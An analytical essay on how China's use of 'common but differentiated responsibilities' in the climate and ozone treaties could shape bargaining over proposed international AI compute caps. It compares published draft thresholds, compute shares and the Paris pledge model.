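# Common but differentiated responsibilities: China's climate-treaty record as a precedent for AI compute caps

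## What the climate treaties asked of states, and what an AI compute cap would ask

Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in international environmental law, all states must act on a shared problem, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. China has relied on the principle since 1992, taking part in the climate and ozone treaties as a developing country. An AI compute cap, a much newer idea, would be an agreed limit on the processing power that anyone may use to train or run artificial intelligence. Several groups have published drafts of one. A cap that left out either the United States or China would achieve little, so it matters how China tends to bargain over such limits, and the environmental treaties provide more than thirty years of evidence.

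### The treaties and the principle

Six agreements make up most of the record.

- Montreal, 1987. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years before the same controls bound them.
- The UNFCCC, 1992. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change committed its parties to the general aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Its annexes list the industrialised states that must lead, and China is not on the lists.
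- Kyoto, 1997. The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised states binding emission targets, at first for 2008 to 2012. It gave developing countries none.
- Copenhagen, 2009. Negotiators failed to produce a successor treaty. They left with a political accord under which states, China among them, wrote down targets or actions of their own.
- Paris, 2015. The Paris Agreement obliges every party to submit a national pledge (in the treaty's language a nationally determined contribution, or NDC), but each state decides what its pledge contains.
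- Kigali, 2016. This amendment brought hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, under the Montreal Protocol. China's group starts its cuts later than the industrialised states and earlier than a group that includes India.

Article 3.1 of the UNFCCC contains the CBDR wording that negotiators have fought over ever since. Under it, parties should protect the climate system on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead.

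The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" combines two grounds for asking less of some states. The first is past contribution, meaning that the countries that emitted most of the greenhouse gas should do most of the repair. The second is present capability, meaning that countries with the money, technology and working administrations should do more, whatever their history. In 1992 the distinction hardly mattered, because the same rich countries ranked highest on both. It matters when a country industrialises late and fast. Within twenty years, such a country can become too capable to be excused on the second ground, while its share of all emissions since the industrial revolution is still modest. A state that argues from past contribution can therefore keep its exemption much longer than one that argues from capability, whose exemption shrinks as it gets richer.

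### What a compute cap could limit

"Compute" is a slippery word. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* it covers both the hardware and the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and a treaty has to keep the two apart because they come in different units. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, use FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) for the number of calculations in a training run, and FLOP per second for the speed of the hardware. Time connects the two:

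$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the total FLOP of a training run, $n$ the number of chips, $p$ the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, $u$ the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ the run's length in seconds.

The usual yardstick for AI compute is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed, in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass $10^{24}$ in under three hours and $10^{27}$ in a little under four months.

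A cap on a single training run limits its total computation, $C$. A developer may still own any number of chips and train any number of models, as long as each run stays under the cap. A cap on a data centre limits $n \times p$, the combined speed of the chips at one site. Very large runs remain possible but slow, which gives developers a reason to spread the work over several sites. A cap on a country's total stock would limit all the chips that the country or its companies hold, including those used only to serve existing models to users.

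An emissions target covers what a whole country emits, and only a cap on a country's total stock of compute works the same way. A cap on training runs is closer to an exhaust standard for car engines, which applies equally to every manufacturer but doesn't limit how many cars a country builds. CBDR developed around national totals, while most of the published drafts set limits on single runs.

### The published drafts

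*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, is the earliest draft considered here. It would require states to prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of $10^{24}$ FLOP and to regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of $10^{21}$ FLOP. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds.

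Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft is the most detailed, and it gives China a named role. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need advance approval. Any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a declared facility open to inspection, and states have 120 days to bring their clusters into such facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the technical body below it.

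*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, compares eight proposals and finds that four specify thresholds. Its table is useful but simplifies the proposals. It lists $10^{25}$ FLOP as a strict cap for Al Ramiah and colleagues, who give the figure only as an example of what regulatory proposals cite, and as a threshold for closer scrutiny. It also puts two speed limits in the same row, though they restrict different things. One is from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others. The other, from "How to not build AGI", a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, restricts how fast a finished model may run when it produces output, not the size of a data centre.

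| Proposal | Training compute: ban above | Training compute: oversight above | Figures for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{21}$ FLOP | none |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP; $10^{23}$ for existing models | $10^{22}$ FLOP | monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none fixed | $10^{25}$ FLOP, as an example | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for a cluster, as an example |
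| Keep the Future Human | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for a model's output; reporting from $10^{18}$ |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | ban above $10^{19}$ FLOP per second; licence above $10^{17}$ |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which determines whom a cap would hurt. A cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP would bar Chinese firms from repeating work they have already done. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, and count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. Under a cap of $10^{27}$, a developer could still train a model with more than 300 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Even equal thresholds could allow different amounts of compute, because Miotti counts operations in 32-bit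 precision, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit or take the raw count, whichever is higher.

None of these drafts sets a figure for a country's total compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest by suggesting quotas on chip production, which would limit how many chips reach the market.

All of these caps are proposals by researchers and campaigners, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist. The compute thresholds that governments have adopted are milder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer may still train the model, but must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer also supplies the compute figure, and there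 is no independent technical check.

### Where China stands in compute

Any argument about fair shares of compute needs to start from the current distribution, and the figures for it are less certain than they look. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives the United States about 75 per cent of frontier AI compute, China 15 and the European Union less than 5. It labels these as estimates for 2025–26, but the American and Chinese figures match those that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025 from a survey of AI supercomputers, so they may be older than the label suggests.

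The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks chip purchases by large owners, has more recent figures. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The total American-owned share was therefore at least 71 per cent, since this figure excludes all other American owners.

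China's share in the same dataset depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11 per cent in gigawatts of electrical power, and assumes a rise to around 15 per cent by 2031. Koopmanschap and Barten report 1.12 million chips for China out of 20.2 million worldwide, which is between 5 and 6 per cent. A country whose chips need more electricity for the same work will have a larger share in gigawatts than in operations. The dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, also excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese estimate and sorts chips by the owner's home country, so capacity that a Chinese firm rents from a foreign company is not counted under China. I would not put much weight on any single figure between 5 and 15 per cent, and negotiators would have good reason to dispute any of them as a baseline.

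China looks much closer when the gap is measured in months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They based this on comparing the models each country had released, and the estimate is now about a year old. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used in frontier training runs also doubles roughly every six months, or grows about fourfold a year. China thus trails by something like one doubling, even though it holds perhaps a fifth of the American stock of compute or less. If a Chinese official cited that smaller stock to plead limited capability, an American counterpart would point to the six-month lag.

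A fixed compute limit would also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, so after three years a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would do what took $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start. Both their draft and Miotti's therefore provide for revising the thresholds, and Miotti expects them to fall.

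Neither draft gives a poorer or later-developing state a higher threshold or a later date. Miotti's text has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, but that article commits the parties only to collaborate in good faith. The MIRI draft gives China a special position opposite to the one it has held in the climate treaties. China would lead the regime with the United States, and the members of the Executive Council would pay the regular budget.

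If the United States proposed a compute cap, China could ask for a different limit, a later one, or compensation. A different limit might mean a higher ceiling for Chinese training runs, or a cap on the national stock of compute that leaves room to grow. If training compute grows fourfold a year, even a one-year delay would let the largest runs quadruple, and a delay of ten years, the grace period of the Montreal Protocol, would let them grow about a millionfold. Compensation could be money or access to the advanced chips that American export controls now restrict.

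## How China was classed as a developing country and kept that status

The UNFCCC classifies countries by name, using two lists annexed to the treaty. China is on neither list, so it has been a developing country under the treaty since 1992 and has never had to win its lighter climate duties case by case.

### Two lists of names

Annex II lists the 24 countries that were members of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich market economies) in 1992, plus the European Economic Community. Annex I lists all of these and eleven countries from the former Soviet bloc, including Russia, Ukraine and Poland. Annex I parties must adopt policies to limit their emissions. Annex II parties must also fund climate action in developing countries and promote technology transfer, according to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* page. All other parties have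 only general duties, such as reporting their emissions and drawing up a national climate programme.

The treaty contains no test for which list a country belongs on. Governments placed themselves and never agreed on criteria, according to *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026), an analysis by an international lawyer at Oxford. Some placements were odd from the start. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) notes that Turkey, as an OECD member, would have owed money to Saudi Arabia, whose output per head was about twice Turkey's. Singapore, Qatar and Kuwait also counted as developing countries.

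China's classification as a developing country fit its income in 1992, when its output per head was below $500 a year. An emissions test would have placed it differently, because only the United States emitted more carbon dioxide. The UNFCCC has no rule that moves a country to Annex I when its income or emissions pass a certain level, although governments knew how to write one. The treaty gives extra latitude to the least developed countries, which it identifies using a separate United Nations list. The UN reviews that list regularly, and countries leave it as they develop.

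### Moving between the lists

Article 4.2(f) of the UNFCCC scheduled one review of the lists by the end of 1998 and required the approval of the country concerned for any change. In 1997, the parties used this provision to adopt *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*, which replaced Czechoslovakia with its two successor states and added Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovenia, with the agreement of the states concerned. Malta and Cyprus joined later, and none of these countries is a large emitter.

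Under Article 4.2(g) of the UNFCCC, a country outside Annex I can also volunteer to accept the emission duties of Annex I countries by notifying the United Nations. Kazakhstan did so in 2000, but China never has. A country that gives this notice counts as an Annex I party under the Kyoto Protocol, although it is not added to the UNFCCC's own list.

Turkey was on both the Annex I and Annex II lists, objected to being on either, and refused to ratify the treaty. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting it from both, but the European Union and Australia wanted Turkey to show first that it would take on some obligations. In 2001 the parties agreed on a compromise that removed Turkey from Annex II, left it on Annex I and recognised its "special circumstances". Turkey ratified in 2004.

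South Korea and Mexico both joined the OECD after 1992, and the European Union argued during the Kyoto talks that all OECD members should accept commitments. Mexico replied that joining an organisation had no bearing on its treaty duties, and both countries stayed off Annex I. In practice, the treaty's lists reflected OECD membership in 1992, and joining later did not automatically move a country onto Annex I.

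If consensus fails, amending the lists takes a three-quarters majority, so developing countries, which make up far more than a quarter of the parties, can block a change. China was already outside the lists and only had to withhold its consent to stay out, while Turkey wanted to leave them and needed the other parties to agree. Russia later proposed amending Article 4.2(f) so that the parties would review the lists periodically. The proposal was on the agenda at the UNFCCC conferences of 2015, 2016 and 2017, but none of them adopted it.

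### How the list became the Kyoto exemption

In 1992, being left off Annex I spared China little, since even the countries on it had no binding national targets. The distinction began to matter more in 1995, when the parties adopted the Berlin Mandate at their first conference, in Berlin. They agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries and ruled out any new commitments for the rest. Negotiators came to call this division the Berlin firewall.

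China defended its developing-country status together with the Group of 77, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate. A draft article at Kyoto in December 1997 would have let developing countries volunteer for emissions targets, but the chairman struck it out after China, India and others objected. The final protocol set binding targets for 37 states and the European Union, which together were to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China, which had no target, signed the protocol in May 1998 and ratified it in August 2002.

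The United States Senate had already rejected this design in July 1997, when it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The senators opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. They warned that the difference in treatment could seriously harm the American economy. Treaties need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so after the resolution Kyoto had no realistic chance of approval. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

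The exemption therefore kept the United States, then the largest emitter, out of the treaty. It also weakened other members' commitment. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* recounts that Canada, Japan and Russia declined to take targets for a second period, partly because the United States was absent and partly because the emissions of Brazil, China and India had grown so much.

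China produced about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1992, about a seventh in 1997 and a little under a third in recent years. Its share had barely changed between the UNFCCC and the senators' vote, and they were objecting to the share they expected it to reach. The UNFCCC's *China* page still lists the country as "Non-Annex I".

### The case for the status and the case against it

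China made its fullest recent defence of the division between developed and developing countries in a submission to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which the UN General Assembly had asked for an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. The People's Republic of China's *Written Statement* (2024) calls the distinction an essential feature of climate law.

China's legal argument rests mainly on the Paris Agreement of 2015. Some governments had told the Court that the agreement moved away from CBDR. China answered that under Article 4.4, developed countries should still lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to "move over time" towards such targets. Each developing country decides how fast to move. China has a strong case on the text, because the agreement kept the two categories and no climate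 treaty has a clause under which a country graduates from one to the other.

The claim that the facts behind the principle are also unchanged is weaker. China's main figure is that developed countries produced 57 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions to date, but its footnote cites a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that covers only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, from 1850 to 2019. Even on that narrower measure, past emissions remain a serious argument, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. But the historical total keeps growing. The ICJ noted another IPCC finding, that 42 per cent of all human emissions up to 2019 dated from 1990 or later. Those emissions built up while the UNFCCC was being negotiated or was already in force, and while China was industrialising.

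China's own account of its capabilities supplied much of the case against its developing-country status. China described itself as the world's largest developing country, still industrialising and urbanising, dependent on coal and heavy industry, and unevenly developed. In the same chapter it reported that it had ended extreme poverty by 2021, had a third of the world's renewable power capacity, and made more than 80 per cent of the world's components for solar equipment. China presented these achievements as proof that it had kept its promises, but they are also evidence of what it is able to do.

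Much of the statement is about developing countries in general. It cites their low emissions per head, their unmet need for finance and the "survival emissions" that poor people cannot avoid. These points apply most strongly to the poorest countries, but the division into developed and developing countries lets China make them for itself too. A critic could accept nearly all of them and still ask why they should excuse the largest current emitter.

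### What the Court said about changing status

The ICJ delivered its advisory opinion in July 2025. Such opinions don't bind states, but states and their courts often treat them as authoritative readings of the law. The judges gave China part of what it wanted by holding that CBDR takes account of historical as well as current emissions, alongside capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani regards this as a significant step, because the main treaties carefully avoid tying differentiation to historical responsibility.

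The Court disagreed with China about how to categorize countries. It described a spectrum from the least to the most developed states. It placed between them states that have "progressed considerably" since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. The judges supported this with a line in the UNFCCC's preamble stating that developing countries' share of emissions will grow. China had quoted the same line to argue that developing countries are entitled to room for growth.

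The ICJ then considered a phrase that the Paris Agreement added to CBDR, "in the light of different national circumstances". The words entered the UN talks in 2014, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China. China thought they changed nothing of substance, while the United States took them to mean that a country's duties, and its category, could change over time. The Court's reading was close to the American one. It held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its present circumstances.

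The judges named no country, but a comment from the University of Auckland treats China as the most obvious case. Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge, disagreed with her colleagues in a separate opinion. She counted 110 developing states in the middle of the spectrum, between 40 developed and 44 least developed ones, and saw no basis in the treaties for such a group without "specific and credible criteria". Rajamani, who was counsel in the case for the Pacific state of Vanuatu, agrees that the criteria are missing but points out that the treaties have none for the other categories either. That seems right. If no category has criteria, nobody can show that China belongs in the middle, and China can show that it belongs with the developing countries only by pointing to the list.

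Rajamani expects the ruling to have little direct effect inside the UN climate talks. The Paris Agreement has no annex classifying countries, so governments describe themselves as developed or developing. They also explain for themselves why their pledges are fair, and the agreement's five-yearly review assesses only the parties' collective progress. A state would have to decide for itself that it belongs between the two categories. She sees more scope for the ruling to have an effect outside the talks, where critics and national courts can judge a government's pledge against the Court's reading.

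### Keeping the name and waiving the benefits

In September 2025, two months after the Court's opinion, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special and differential treatment in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The term covers the longer deadlines and softer rules that WTO agreements give to developing members. The announcement partly separated China's developing-country status from the privileges that come with it in trade. As under the Paris Agreement, WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries.

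The announcement was narrow. Chinese officials stressed that China would keep its status as a developing country. It also kept the treatment that existing agreements already allow, and it made no promise about climate. South Korea had taken a similar step in 2019. Still, the announcement shows that Beijing can give up the lighter duties of a developing country while continuing to call itself one.

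### Sorting countries for a compute cap

None of the published drafts for a compute cap sorts countries into two lists. If negotiators tried to, the criterion they chose would determine which list China was on. The table uses the previous section's estimates of compute and capability, with the World Bank's income classes for the second row.

| Test | Stricter duties | Lighter duties | China |
|---|---|---|---|
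| OECD membership, as in 1992 | United States, most of western Europe, Japan | China, India, South Korea, Singapore, the Gulf states | Lighter |
| Income per head | The same countries, plus South Korea, Singapore and the richer Gulf states | India, Indonesia, most of Africa | Lighter, but near the line |
| Stock of AI compute | United States, then China | Most other countries | Stricter, unless the line catches only the United States |
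| Frontier capability | United States and China | Nearly all other countries | Stricter |

The income test would not give China a lighter duty for long. The World Bank put its national income per head for 2024 at around $13,700, a few hundred dollars below the high-income threshold. Income is also a poor guide to which countries can train a frontier model. The test would put the full duty on Portugal, where it would have little effect, and a lighter one on any poorer country that hosted a very large data centre.

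A test based on compute would start an argument over where to set the threshold. China's share of the world's compute is small compared with that of the United States, but MUFG estimates that it is larger than the entire European Union's, so China is behind only in comparison with the United States. Beijing would therefore want a threshold relative to the leading country, for instance half that country's stock of compute, while Washington would want an absolute threshold.

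Frontier capability is the hardest test for China to escape. Scher and colleagues estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. Very few other countries had developers that close. Frontier capability is also the test that best fits the purpose of a cap on training runs, which is to stop anyone from building systems above a certain level. A country that emitted little could stay outside the climate treaties' targets for a while without defeating their purpose, but a country six months behind the frontier and exempt from a cap could reach whatever level the others had agreed not to pass.

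American senators would have a stronger objection to exempting China from compute caps than they had to exempting developing countries from emissions targets in 1997. The senators behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution feared that factories and jobs would move to countries without targets. With AI, senators would also have a military rival to consider. A treaty that capped American developers' compute while Chinese developers kept expanding theirs would be very unlikely to win two-thirds of the Senate, so China probably could not get a complete exemption like the one it had under Kyoto.

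The form of Annex I would suit AI badly. It lists countries by name, with no test for which countries belong on it, and it took two or three decades to look badly out of date on emissions. The compute used in frontier training is growing about fourfold a year, so a list of AI powers could be wrong within two or three years. The parties would need to write a test into the original treaty, because any country left off the list would have good reason to refuse a later change, as China has had since 1992.

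A little-known Kyoto exemption offers a better model. Iceland argued that a single new factory could upset the emissions of a very small economy, and asked that such projects not count towards its target. Canada and the European Union asked whether industry would move to Iceland as a result. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* describes how the parties agreed to the exemption in 2001 but limited it to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A compute treaty could likewise exempt every country whose total stock of compute stays below a stated threshold. If foreign developers moved their data centres to an exempt country to avoid the cap, its stock would pass the threshold and the exemption would end without a vote. China would be far above any threshold low enough to be useful. It could still sign as a developing country, as it does at the WTO, while accepting the same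 limit on training runs as the United States.

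## From exemption to pledges that each state sets for itself

In late November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen conference, China announced its first target for limiting emissions. The target was voluntary and limited carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, so total emissions could keep rising. At the conference, China's negotiators fought against a global target.

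### The 2050 goal at Copenhagen

Industrialised states wanted the Copenhagen text to set a goal of halving world emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Australia backed this goal on behalf of the Umbrella Group, a bloc of industrialised states outside the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009). China refused, even though developed countries would have cut their own emissions by 80 per cent.

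In *When China said "no"*, the journalist Cao Haili explains the refusal with a calculation by Lü Xuedu, a Chinese delegate. The world emitted about 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, so halving that would leave 10.5 billion tonnes a year for the whole world. China alone emitted 6 billion in 2005, and its emissions were growing fast.

Lü's calculation leaves out the 80 per cent cut. If $W$ is what the world emitted in 1990 and $D$ is what the developed countries emitted, the amount left for developing countries in 2050 is

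$$R = 0.5W - 0.2D$$

Industrialised countries emitted roughly two-thirds of the 1990 total, or 14 billion tonnes. Under the goal, they would have kept 2.8 billion and left 7.7 billion for all developing countries together. If China had stayed at its 2005 level, India, Africa, Latin America and the rest of developing Asia would have had 1.7 billion tonnes between them. The goal set no limit for China, but anyone could work one out by subtraction. Even if the rich countries had promised to emit nothing, developing countries would have had 10.5 billion tonnes between them, which is less than China emits today.

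The Copenhagen Accord left out both percentages and kept a goal of limiting warming to 2°C. That goal also restricts emissions, since the IPCC's chair told the conference that world emissions would have to peak by 2015 to keep warming between 2.0 and 2.4°C. But it was much easier for China to accept than the percentages, because converting a temperature into an emissions limit in tonnes for one country requires a long chain of disputable assumptions.

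Ed Miliband, then the British climate secretary, accused China of trying to "hijack" the accord. Cao replies that India also opposed caps on developing countries, and that the United States had little to offer. The American climate bill of the time would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, or only about 4 per cent below their 1990 level. Cao is probably right that a strong treaty was unachievable anyway, but she doesn't answer the narrower charge that China blocked a long-term goal the industrialised states were ready to accept.

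Meanwhile, China was changing its climate policy at home. Conrad's *China in Copenhagen* (2012) describes an energetic domestic programme alongside a rigid position abroad, and argues that China's leaders hesitated to bring their new interests into the talks. Dialogue Earth's *Entering the mainstream* adds that the blame surprised China and strongly affected its approach to later negotiations.

The conference only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord, and countries that supported it could sign up afterwards. Lin and Buhi (2010), in *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle*, nevertheless regard it as a turning point because it was the first climate agreement to set out responsibilities for large developing countries such as China and India. That slightly overstates the change, since the UNFCCC already gave every party general duties. But China had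 not previously put a national target of its own into an international process.

### The joint announcement of November 2014

Two years after Copenhagen, the parties met in Durban and decided to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all parties". *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* recounts that their decision did not explicitly mention CBDR, and that several observers thought differential treatment was finished. China could no longer expect the next agreement to exempt it outright, but it could still influence what kind of duty it would have.

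Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping largely settled the shift from exemption to self-set pledges in Beijing on 12 November 2014. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, with best efforts to peak earlier, and to get around 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, the two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gases.

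The American pledge set a limit for 2025 that anyone could calculate from the 2005 emissions figure. China's 2014 pledge gave a date for its emissions to peak but no maximum, so nobody could calculate how much it might emit in 2030 or any earlier year. China had also avoided committing to anything that implied a tonnage at Copenhagen.

The presidents also committed to reaching a 2015 agreement that would reflect CBDR "in light of different national circumstances". A UN conference in Lima adopted the phrase the following month, and Articles 2 and 4 of the Paris Agreement repeat it almost word for word.

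States could already describe their own circumstances to some extent before the Paris Agreement. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* points out that Article 4.8 of the UNFCCC recognises nine kinds of developing country with special needs, from small islands to exporters of fossil fuels, and defines none of them. Governments declared for themselves that they belonged to one. In 1992 this mainly affected claims for assistance, whereas under the Paris Agreement governments also decide for themselves how much to limit their emissions.

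### How the Paris cycle works

Under Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national pledges "that it intends to achieve". The word "shall" creates a legal duty to have a pledge. Parties must also intend to achieve it and take domestic measures aimed at doing so, but the agreement does not require them to succeed.

| Step | What the agreement requires | What the state decides |
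|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Prepare a national pledge | The type of target, its level and its base year |
| Submission | File a pledge every five years and explain it | How to argue that it is fair |
| Action at home | Pursue measures aimed at meeting the pledge | Which measures to use |
| Reporting | Report on emissions and progress, normally every two years | Some details, if a developing country lacks capacity |
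| Stocktake | Review collective progress with the other parties every five years | What to change in response |
| Next pledge | Go beyond the previous one | By how much |

A state breaks the Paris Agreement if it files no pledge, but not if it files one, makes a serious effort and misses the target. The ICJ's 2025 opinion somewhat narrowed states' freedom by holding that they must exercise due diligence both in setting their pledges and in carrying them out. The court still treated this as a duty of conduct rather than result. The committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

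The stocktake compares the sum of all countries' efforts with the temperature goal and leaves each government to draw its own conclusions. The next one is due in 2028. The sum is still too small. According to the Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*, a draft decision in November 2026 conceded that the world would warm by about 2.6°C even if every country carried out its current plan in full. (Governments never adopted that draft, since the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable states rejected it, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.)

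### What China and the United States got from it

Under the Paris Agreement, China could take part fully without negotiating its target with anyone. It could choose a measure that suited a growing economy, and no other government could formally reject the choice. The collective goal in Article 4.1 caused China little difficulty, because the article calls for world emissions to peak "as soon as possible" and recognises that this "will take longer for developing country Parties". In return, China gave up the exemption from targets it had under Kyoto. It now has to file a pledge, report on it, and go further every five years.

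China still defends this bargain. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, the European Union, Britain and others wanted new guidance to make future pledges quantifiable and comparable, without distinguishing between developed and developing countries. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports that China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries group, saw no need for new features and said the discussion should not be about common targets. The small island states and the least developed countries sided with the Europeans, so China no longer spoke for the whole developing world. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the parties reached no consensus and the item moves to the next conference.

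The United States obtained a pledge from China, as the Senate had demanded in 1997, and could join the agreement without the Senate's approval. The Obama administration held that a president could accept the agreement alone as long as it contained no binding emission target. The United States nearly lost this option on the last day in Paris, when the final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. The American delegation objected, and the organisers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction.

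A president could bring the United States into the Paris Agreement alone, so a later president could withdraw the same way. The United States signed in April 2016, left on 4 November 2020 and returned on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. President Trump's government gave notice again on 27 January 2025. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) set the exit for 27 January 2026, since the agreement requires one year's notice. The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* notes that no other country has withdrawn.

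The Trump administration has also given notice that the United States is leaving the UNFCCC, which it ratified in 1992 with the Senate's consent. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice (2026). As of late November 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the parent treaty for another three months. Only UNFCCC parties can join the Paris Agreement, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains, so a later president who wanted to return to it would have to rejoin the UNFCCC first. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough for that.

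China therefore has good reason to doubt any American promise backed only by a president's signature. A compute agreement modeled on Paris would have the same weakness, and one with binding limits would probably need 67 votes in the Senate.

### A nationally determined compute pledge

If states copied the Paris form for AI, each government would write its own compute pledge. To be of any use to the others, it would have to state at least:

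- whether it limits single training runs, data centres or the national stock of chips, and in which unit;
- whether it covers military projects and chips that domestic firms rent abroad;
- the limit itself, or the year in which growth is to stop;
- the domestic rules behind it, such as licences for large clusters;
- what the government will report, and how often.

The United States might promise that no American developer would exceed $10^{27}$ FLOP in a training run before 2030. China might promise that its largest runs would stop growing around 2030. China's promise would resemble its 2014 pledge, but it would barely limit compute. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, runs could be about 250 times larger than today's after four years. The five-year cycle would also be too slow, because at that rate the largest runs would grow about a thousandfold between one pledge and the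 next.

A faster cycle wouldn't solve the main problem. Climate damage depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. If one country pledges too little, the world warms more than it should, but the other countries' cuts still reduce the damage. The drafts that would ban large training runs assume a different kind of danger, in which a single system trained above some level $T$ could cause the catastrophe. If $c_i$ is the largest run that country $i$ allows, safety then requires

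$$\max(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n) < T$$

The loosest pledge would set the world's effective limit. If nineteen countries limited their developers to $10^{24}$ FLOP and a twentieth chose $10^{27}$, developers in the twentieth could still train models with up to $10^{27}$ FLOP, and the other nineteen would have given up their own large models for little benefit. Each government would also be tempted to set its limit just above what its leading company already planned to use.

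This objection holds only if such a level exists. If the risk instead rises gradually with the number of powerful models and the number of people who control them, each country's restraint would remove part of it, and self-set pledges would work more as they do for emissions. Nobody knows where $T$ lies, or whether one number could describe it. But someone who supports a cap because one system could be catastrophic can't consistently let each government set its own cap.

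The 2014 announcement is a better model for AI than the Paris Agreement that followed, because pledges by the American and Chinese governments alone would cover most of the developers able to train the largest models. However, the two governments would have to make the same kind of pledge, which they did not do in 2014.

### Reporting before limits

Supporters of pledges can reply that binding limits need groundwork, which pledges would provide. The climate treaties offer some support for this. In 1992, five years before Kyoto set any binding targets, the UNFCCC required governments to report their emissions. At first, countries had to compile their figures only "to the extent [their] capacities permit". By the time negotiators bargained over percentage targets, they had national inventories to measure them from.

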